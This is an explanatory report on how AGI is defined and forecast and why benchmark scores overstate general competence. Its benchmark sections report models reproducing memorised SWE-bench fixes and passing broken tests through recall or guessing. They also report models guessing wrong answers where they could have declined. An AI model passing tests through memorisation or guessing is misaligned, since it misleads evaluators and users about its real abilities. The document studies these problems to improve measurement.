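None of these definitions matches the composite reading, in which the AI's weighted total beats every person's, so a forecaster who means that reading will have to write a definition. The psychometric score combines results across many abilities but compares AI with an educated adult. TED-AI and the top DeepMind level compare AI with the best people, but task by task.

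### Two dates 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They asked one group the HLMI question and another the full-automation question, and got 1,714 and 774 usable answers respectively. They fitted a curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. The "median" date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

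For HLMI that year was 2047. For full automation of labour it was 2116. The 10% dates were closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

The two dates are in the wrong order, because full automation should come no later than HLMI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possible ones. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. When asked about occupations, some respondents may have thought only of physical work, or estimated when machines would be adopted despite being told not to. The full-automation group may also have given later dates because they had just thought about hard cases. They had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated,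 most often in computer and mathematical work.

Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's full-automation question as requiring "economic deployment", although the question specifically excluded adoption. If careful readers can misread it, some respondents probably did too.

The form of the question also affects the forecast date. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability of the event within each. For HLMI, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away, around 2040, and the second group's was 34 years away, around 2057. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally because they didn't know which form is more accurate.

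This 17-year difference is larger than the widely reported shift in the HLMI date, which moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The HLMI shift was real, because even the slower group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. But comparing a forecast made in one form with a later one made in the other could show a shift of this size even if nobody had changed their mind.

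Forecasts can also give similar dates for different events. The respondents of 2012 and 2013 gave even odds that machines would match a typical human at most professions by 2040 to 2050. A decade later, the date for a much harder event, machines beating human workers at every task, fell in the same range.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel about a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports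 that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI happening at all. With an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different answers, but it would be wrong to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

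The institute's definition is also easier to meet than HLMI in nearly every respect. It leaves out physical work, lets the AI fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost more than a person. If the two groups of experts agreed about the technology, the panel should have given an earlier date than the 2023 survey's 2047, but it gave a later one. This may be partly because the panel's question is about a product on sale that most panellists recognise as AGI, whereas the survey question was only about feasibility. The two groups also consist of different people. The definition of AGI doesn't explain all of the difference between forecasts.

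A footnote in the same article describes the event differently, as AI outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". In an occupation of 100,000 people, 10,000 are above the 90th percentile, and an AI could meet the main definition without coming near the best of them.

In an earlier survey, the institute asked what share of panellists would agree that a given scenario had come about. titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misread the question. Suppose a forecaster gives a scenario a 60% chance and expects nearly every panellist to recognise it if it happens. His best guess of the share who will agree might be 95%, but his probability for the scenario is 60%. The institute corrected the wording of its report and maintained that its main findings stood. The 2026 question avoids this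 error by asking for the probability that more than half will agree.

Even a clear question can get very different answers in different formats. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 test by the institute that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", with some examples of other risks to guide them, it was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The effect is probably weaker for AGI within a few decades, because those probabilities are not so small, but it's still a good reason to keep the answer format the same from one survey to the next.

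Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, gives much earlier dates. On 20 June 2026, its median for the first "weakly general" AI was June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. For the first "general AI", which must pass harder tests, including one in robotics, the median was February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. Many of the same people probably answered both questions, so the gap of more than four years shows the effect of the definition better than a comparison between surveys does. Sarma and colleagues suspect that Metaculus dates are early partly because its questions need specific tests so that they can be settled, and such tests are easier to meet than a broad idea of AGI.

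| Event | Who answered, and when | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Most professions, at the level of a typical human | experts, 2012–13 | 2040–2050 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | AI researchers, 2022 | 2060 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation (full automation of labour) | AI researchers, 2022 | 2164 |
| Every occupation (full automation of labour) | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
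| Beats the 90th-percentile professional | panel experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Beats the 90th-percentile professional | superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus users, June 2026 | June 2028 |
| "General" AI | Metaculus users, June 2026 | February 2033 |

Some forecasters expect even faster progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, which uses TED-AI in its forecasting model. The update's title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This date isn't directly comparable with the others, because an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is a different event.

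Some of these forecasters would still disagree if they shared a definition. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when the definition is fixed. Experts also disagree about much narrower events. Sarma and colleagues report that in the institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

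Track records haven't settled the matter either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Both groups may expect similar results next year and disagree about what happens after that, in which case short-term questions won't show which group is right.

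### One claim, several verdicts

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The research firm Forrester agreed with Huang, but only under its own August 2025 definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester says Astra has reached the first stage, but that stage requires only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision, which seems neither autonomous nor general.

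In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones more systematically tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and adds a sixth position that rejects any single definition. It then assesses whether the claim holds under each, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

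| What counts | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results on tasks | can certify the claim | holds if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing paid work (OpenAI's charter) | undecided | no evidence that AI could replace workers broadly |
| Position on a scale (Levels of AGI) | not certified | the systems were only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | not certified | serious gaps, especially in long-term memory |
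| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | not certified | poor results on novel puzzles that people find easy |
| Nothing; AGI has no single meaning | declines to answer | there is no threshold to apply |

The definitions in the first and fourth rows both compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they lead to different verdicts because beating that person at many tasks is much easier than matching them at everything.

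This is a useful demonstration but weak evidence. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, composed the claim, wrote the scoring rules and applied them, and no independent raters have checked whether they would reach the same verdicts. The paper acknowledges this. The result also follows partly from the claim's wording, because an argument from success at "many" tasks can satisfy only a definition for which many tasks are enough. The verdicts may already be out of date, particularly the one on learning, since Forrester reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the newest ARC-AGI puzzles with the organisers' own software.

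The paper's second part is more useful to someone writing a forecast. For each definition, it records who wrote it, who gains or loses from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones stresses that an interest in the outcome doesn't make a definition wrong. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, which is a reason to have someone other than Huang resolve the forecast, but not to think he was mistaken.

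OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why this matters when money depends on whether AGI has been reached. Both companies had strong reasons to define AGI carefully, yet they changed the arrangement twice in seven years. According to public reports that Aguilera Briones cites, the terms in force from 2019 let OpenAI itself initially decide whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration, which would end some of Microsoft's exclusive rights. In April 2026 they changed the agreement again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. They didn't publish their reasons.

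### The case against a single threshold

Some researchers would drop the threshold. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence isn't general, so it makes no sense to define general intelligence by comparison with people. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary chess programs beat him easily. People seem general, they say, only because we can't see what we are unable to do. They also argue that a system with limited resources does worse at any one task if it has to cover all the others, and that nobody can test a system on everything because the list of tasks keeps growing.

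A different proposed goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. Progress would mean learning new tasks faster.

Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had objected to the first argument. They said that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

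A forecast that AI will be smarter than any individual human compares AI with people, so it is little affected even if human intelligence isn't general. The argument from limited resources is also weaker here than it looks, because a general system may well play worse chess than a program built for chess and still beat Carlsen.

The difficulty of testing is a serious objection, but it also applies to the proposed alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A clairvoyant could not say when it will arrive without asking which tasks are important and how quickly the system must learn them.

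Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to have major effects but think that, like other technologies, it will take time to spread. Sarma and colleagues cite them, along with economic historians, on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. If AI follows that pattern, knowing when a system first passes a test will be little help in predicting when work or daily life will change. Sarma and colleagues add that software spreads much faster than electric motors did, and that capable AI might speed up its own adoption. They recommend separate dates for when a capability first exists, when it is in wide use, and when society begins to change measurably.

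That is good advice for planning, but each of those dates needs its own threshold. Without one, a forecaster can describe a trend but can't give a date that anyone could check. The threshold doesn't have to mark a turning point. Statisticians use a poverty line to count poor households, although crossing it by a dollar doesn't change anyone's life.

A forecaster can also depend less on any one definition by giving dates for several. For example, she might put even odds on AI beating the median professional at 90% of non-physical tasks by 2028, the 90th-percentile professional by 2030 and the best person at each task by 2035. If the first event happens in 2027 and the second hasn't happened by 2033, readers learn that she was too cautious about AI reaching the median and too optimistic about its progress from there to the 90th percentile, which they couldn't have learned from a single date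 for AGI.

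## Why beating people on benchmarks does not show general competence

Any definition a forecaster adopts requires measuring the AI, usually with benchmarks. When an AI scores higher than people on a benchmark, journalists often conclude that AI is more able than people. The history of language tests gives reason to doubt that conclusion. In January 2021, AI systems overtook the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks less than two years old, yet few companies would have trusted those systems to answer a customer's letter. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) examined SuperGLUE and a reading test called SQuAD. It found errors in the answer keys, and it found that some comparisons scored people and machines on different sets of questions.

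Even with a fair human comparison, which is a subject of its own, the step from a test score to general competence relies on five assumptions:

1. The tasks require the ability that the test claims to measure.
2. The tasks are new to the system.
3. The marking is correct.
4. The ability carries over to tasks outside the test.
5. The available tests cover the range of things people do.

### Measuring the right ability

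Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A tax question in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows how a test can lack it. A client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, because the seller must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. The agent would have got full marks on an exam that asked whether both dates qualify, but a good accountant would have warned her about the deadline. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but the missing deadline is easy to check.

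Software benchmarks have a similar weakness. Most run a program's automated tests on the AI's change and count the change as correct if the tests pass. A change can pass and still be so untidy, or so unlike the rest of the project, that the people who maintain the project would reject it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore asked in *Introducing FrontierCode* whether a maintainer would merge the change into the project's code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains the grading. An agent works alone on a real problem from an open-source project. Its change must pass tests the agent has not seen, and graders also check the change against maintainers' written requirements for behaviour, style and the project's conventions.

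Cognition, a coding company, released version 2.0 of its FrontierCode benchmark in October 2026. In Anthropic's comparison the next month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, at 49.1%. Much weaker models had passed 80% on an older repair test, SWE-bench Verified. The gap reflects harder tasks as well as stricter marking. The 49.1% score doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is worse than human programmers, because maintainers reject plenty of human contributions too. But it does show that passing tests and writing code that a project would accept are not the same ability.

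In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found common weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so many published leads could be due to chance.

### Tasks the system has seen before

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well without having the ability being tested, just as a student who has seen the exam paper can get a high mark without knowing the subject.

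SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after experienced engineers had checked the tasks, and for a time nearly every AI company reported its score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it.

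One reason was that the projects and their repairs are public, and AI developers train models on such code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 rounds. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact wording from the problem description, for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair, including the line numbers.

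Contamination can also help a model pass an otherwise almost impossible test. One task's hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, and used it. A skilled programmer who had never read Django's release notes would probably have failed. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, but did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

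The usual protection is to keep the tasks secret. A core principle of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, is that the test taker must not know what the test will be. Secrecy is difficult with commercial models because the testers have to send the questions to the company's computers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk of leaks for the 120 puzzles used that way. The foundation's competitions avoid the problem by running each entry offline on puzzles that no company has received.

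### Faulty marking

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that the tests often rejected correct work. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the description, so a working program that used another name would fail.

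According to the audit, about 82 of the 500 tasks had serious faults. A system that solved all of the other 418 and no others would score 83.6%. To score over 90%, it would also have to pass at least 33 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. Khoja's forecast of a score above 90% by the end of August 2026 was therefore partly a forecast about lucky guesses and memorised answers. Even if it had come true, the score would have been hard to interpret as evidence of software skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also rates the benchmark as "Flawed".

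OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests reject correct repairs, and others check so little that an unfinished repair passes. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most about 70 points of the leading model's 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

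Marking errors matter most when the AI's score is close to the human standard. If an AI leads the best person by two points on a test where a tenth of the answers are wrongly marked, nobody can tell which is better without checking the disputed answers.

### From puzzles to office work

A test can have good tasks, secret questions and accurate marking and still be a poor guide to abilities it doesn't test. Psychologists and AI researchers use "transfer" to mean that an ability carries over from one kind of task to another. The ARC-AGI series is well suited to studying transfer because Chollet designed the puzzles to measure how well a system learns something new.

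In ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026). ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The best system at launch scored 0.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Scores since then have depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and use.

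| System on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The alternative also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the alternative harness, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting turned off, far more than it scored under the standard harness with the setting at its maximum.

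The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as a reason to distrust the 99.9%. It correctly notes that some reports misleadingly compared that score with an older model's 7.8% under the standard harness. But the memory features contain no information about the games, any developer can use them, and human players can also remember their earlier moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's own rule that software made for the benchmark is not allowed, while general settings available to every customer are. By that rule, 99.9% is a legitimate score for the whole system.

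GPT-6 Astra is very good at learning unfamiliar games. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with the best human players. The foundation also says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

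The puzzle scores of two other systems show why transfer has to be tested separately. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025, with 37.6%. A year later, a network with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, nobody could have worked out from them that Opus 4.5 could also write software and summarise a contract, while a puzzle network of that size cannot.

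A high score also does not necessarily come from one general skill. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the same leaderboard, using an open-source language model on four graphics processors. Separate agents write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many such design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own. Some of these choices may help with other work, but each would need testing there.

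Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including those two successors. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

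The 65% is the share of grading requirements that a model met, not the share of tasks it finished. Small failure rates compound over a long job. An agent that meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time, independently, meets all ten only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This may partly explain why agents do worse when graders require complete work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed only about one in four tasks on a July benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley.

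Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and the test compared AI with a required standard rather than with a particular person. One employee probably couldn't do all 11 tasks to that standard either, since few people are both good graphic designers and good research planners. The result therefore counts against the best-specialist reading of "smarter than any individual human", but it doesn't settle the composite reading, under which the AI only needs a higher total than each person.

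### Uneven abilities and missing tests

The available tests, even taken together, are a biased sample of what people do. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and often set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do rather than by what people can do. It is easier to grade a mathematics problem with one numerical answer than to grade how well someone calms an angry client or recognizes when a project is no longer worth finishing. Developers also find it easier to train models on tasks that a computer can grade, so AI would probably do worst on the tasks that the tests leave out.

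This selection matters because a system's abilities don't all rise together. The Next Web lists results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, for GPT-6 Astra and the model it replaced. Astra scored around 80 points higher on long office tasks, on a rating scale like the one for chess players. On another set of tasks, weighted by economic value, it scored lower by about the same amount. It also did worse at customer support for banking, scientific programming and working with very long documents. Its total on the firm's combined index was the same as its predecessor's, although any one of these tests alone would have shown a clear advance or a clear decline.

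A model can do well in other areas and still have a gap in factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models in November 2026 and found it strong in science. But on the firm's knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

This percentage is easy to misread. The test allows a model to say that it doesn't know. The firm takes all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly and calculates what share of them it answered wrongly when it could have declined. In a simplified case without partly correct answers:

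hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 236 wrong and declines 164. Its rate is 59%, because it gave wrong answers to 236 of the 400 questions it didn't get right, though only 23.6% of all its responses are wrong. A second model gets 300 right and 350 wrong, and declines 350. Its rate is lower, at 50%, but it gives many more wrong answers. A model that can't answer any of the questions and declines them all has a rate of zero. The rate measures how well a system avoids answering questions it would get wrong, not how many it can answer correctly or how often a user will get a false answer.

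Other tests share a name but measure different things. OpenAI reported a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test, while Artificial Analysis measured 51% on its own test. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI hadn't even disclosed how many questions the internal test contained. A forecast that mentions hallucination should specify the test and how the rate is calculated.

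Human exams take some abilities for granted. A medical exam doesn't check whether candidates can remember what happened last week, since nearly everyone who passes can. Examiners test only the abilities that distinguish one candidate from another. A machine can therefore do very well on the exam while lacking an ability it doesn't test, such as storing long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

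### In defence of benchmarks

People's abilities are uneven too, and some critics of AI hold it to a standard that no human could meet. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless at algebra and still be considered intelligent, so a single odd mistake doesn't prove that an AI system lacks general competence. The composite reading allows for such gaps. The business professor Ethan Mollick's phrase for Claude Fable 5.2, "jagged AGI", which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes a system that has them. But the comparison with people doesn't defend a best-specialist claim, and even a composite claim needs tests that include the weak areas.

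Another defence is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one underlying factor accounted for most of the differences between language models across standard tests. Researchers use this pattern to combine benchmarks into one index. Epoch's work tasks also fit the pattern, since the two leaders on those tasks in October were at or near the top of Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Benchmarks are therefore a reasonable guide to which of two AI systems is more capable.

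Benchmark scores are a worse guide to whether an AI is more capable than a person than to whether one AI is more capable than another, because a correlation within one group may not hold between groups. Among people, arm span is close to height, but a large male orangutan has an arm span of more than two metres and stands only about 1.4 metres tall. Similarly, an AI and a person with equal scores in mathematics may differ enormously in memory or in managing a project, even if mathematics scores predict both abilities among AIs.

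The strongest argument for benchmarks, or at least against dismissing them, is that models' failures disappear quickly. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two leading models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By September, it was wrong to conclude from those scores that language models can't learn new games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

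Some failures also come from the test itself, so a low score can understate general competence as badly as a high score can overstate it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with settings that preserved its reasoning and condensed long histories.

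Rapid progress gives forecasters reason to expect any particular gap to close soon, but showing that it has already closed requires results from current systems. Selection can also skew scores in either direction. Designers who want a lasting benchmark look for tasks that current AI fails, so early scores make AI look worse than it would on a fair sample of tasks. Once the benchmark is well known, developers work on improving their results, and later scores may make AI look better than it would on such a sample.

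The same process soon saturates a benchmark, which means the leading scores get so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate good systems from better ones. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and ARC-AGI-3 took about six months under the more generous harness. Saturation is a particular problem for claims about "any individual human", because if a person can also get 100%, the AI can only tie, however much better it might be on harder tasks.

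### Evidence that would count

Evidence for general competence should be hard to explain by memorisation or by a favourable choice of tasks. Tasks written after the model was trained deal with memorisation. Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks that add new questions every month, computer-generated tests created at the time of use, and private questions under strict access controls. The people who hold the questions should not work for the company whose model is being tested.

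Even new, secret questions can all be of one kind, so the choice of tasks matters as much as how new they are. If tasks are drawn at random from an agreed list, an observer can estimate how much of the list an AI falls short on. Suppose the AI matches or beats the best person on all 60 tasks drawn from a long list. If it fell short on 5% of the list, its chance of passing all 60 would be only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The observer could then be fairly confident that it falls short on less than 5% of the list. With one failure in 60, that limit rises to about 8%. The estimate is worthless if the developer chose the 60 tasks, and it applies only to the list from which they were drawn.

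A sceptic who knows how the AI works and expects it to fail can look for weaknesses that the list of tasks misses, choosing new tasks after seeing the AI's published results. Three failures in 20 attempts would prove that the AI has gaps, but not that it fails at 15% of all tasks, because the sceptic was looking for failures. If several determined sceptics find nothing that a capable person does better, that is much stronger evidence of general competence than another high score on a familiar test. The sceptics should have to choose tasks that some person can do under the same limits of time and money.

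Results from ordinary use show things that short tests miss, such as whether the work is still sound a month later. They also favour AI in some ways, because people tend to give it jobs they expect it to do well and may correct its mistakes without recording them. The newsletter Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens testing GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Forecasters should give such extensive testing some weight, especially against older benchmarks, but the testers chose the tasks themselves. A better record would include every job an organisation gave the AI over several months, how much people helped, and whether the customer or maintainer accepted the result.

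ARC-AGI-4 should provide some of this evidence. ARC Prize plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. A company that believes its current model has general competence could publish a prediction of the model's score before seeing any of the tasks.

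## Single-number scales of machine ability

A forecast with a 2030 deadline can't safely rely on any existing test, because benchmarks saturate so quickly. A scale that outlasts individual tests would avoid this problem, and a bet on one number is simpler than a bet on sixty tasks. The four available scales are IQ, capability indices like Epoch AI's, the time horizon that the testing organisation METR estimates, and perplexity. A scale can settle whether AI is smarter than any individual human only if it measures something close to general competence and people can be placed on it. Measuring how far ahead the AI is, or how fast it is catching up, also requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal differences in ability.

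### IQ tests

An IQ score expresses a person's rank among people of the same age. The test's publisher gives the test to a sample of people, called the norm group, and ranks them by how many questions they answer correctly. The publisher then sets the middle score for each age to 100 and places the other ranks on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Someone with an IQ of 115 did better than 84% of people of the same age, someone with 130 better than 97.7%, and someone with 145 better than 99.87%.

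Equal steps in score are therefore equal only as distances on the bell curve. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%. The scoring procedure doesn't show that these two steps require the same gain in ability.

The scale is also weakest at the top, which is the range that matters for a claim about "any individual human." In a norm group of 2,000, one would expect fewer than three people above 145. If the bell curve held at the extremes, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be about 195, but no norm group is nearly large enough to establish what performance that score would require.

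Newspapers sometimes report an IQ for a chatbot. Apart from the risk that the questions were in its training data, norms based on people can give an above-average IQ to an AI that gets the lowest possible score on several subtests. Many IQ tests combine ten subtests, each scored from 1 to 19 with a human average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose an AI gets 19 on six of them and 1 on the other four, perhaps because it can repeat any string of digits but can't make sense of the pictures. Its total is 118, compared with 100 for the average person. If each pair of subtests has a correlation of 0.5 among people, the standard deviation of the total is about 22, and the AI's IQ is 112.

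A person with an IQ of 112 is usually a little better than average at most mental tasks, so an employer can make a rough guess about work that isn't on the test. The same guess about the AI would be badly wrong, because it beats nearly everyone at six abilities and loses to nearly everyone at four, a profile that almost no one in the norm group has. Even when psychologists compare people from two countries, they first check that the questions measure the same ability in both. There is much less reason to assume this for a machine. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that machines are starting to exceed people in important ways, but he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the intelligence produced by current methods is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". The psychometric AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues uses psychologists' list of abilities but doesn't rank the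 machine among people.

### Capability indices

A capability index drops the human norm group and compares AI systems with each other. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had taken different tests. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or system, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the slope, which measures how sharply the question separates strong performers from weak ones. When θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a slope of 1, it rises to 73% when θ is one unit above b, 88% at two units and 95% at three.

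The formula makes it possible to compare systems that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Model B | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| Model C | not taken | 73% | 5 |

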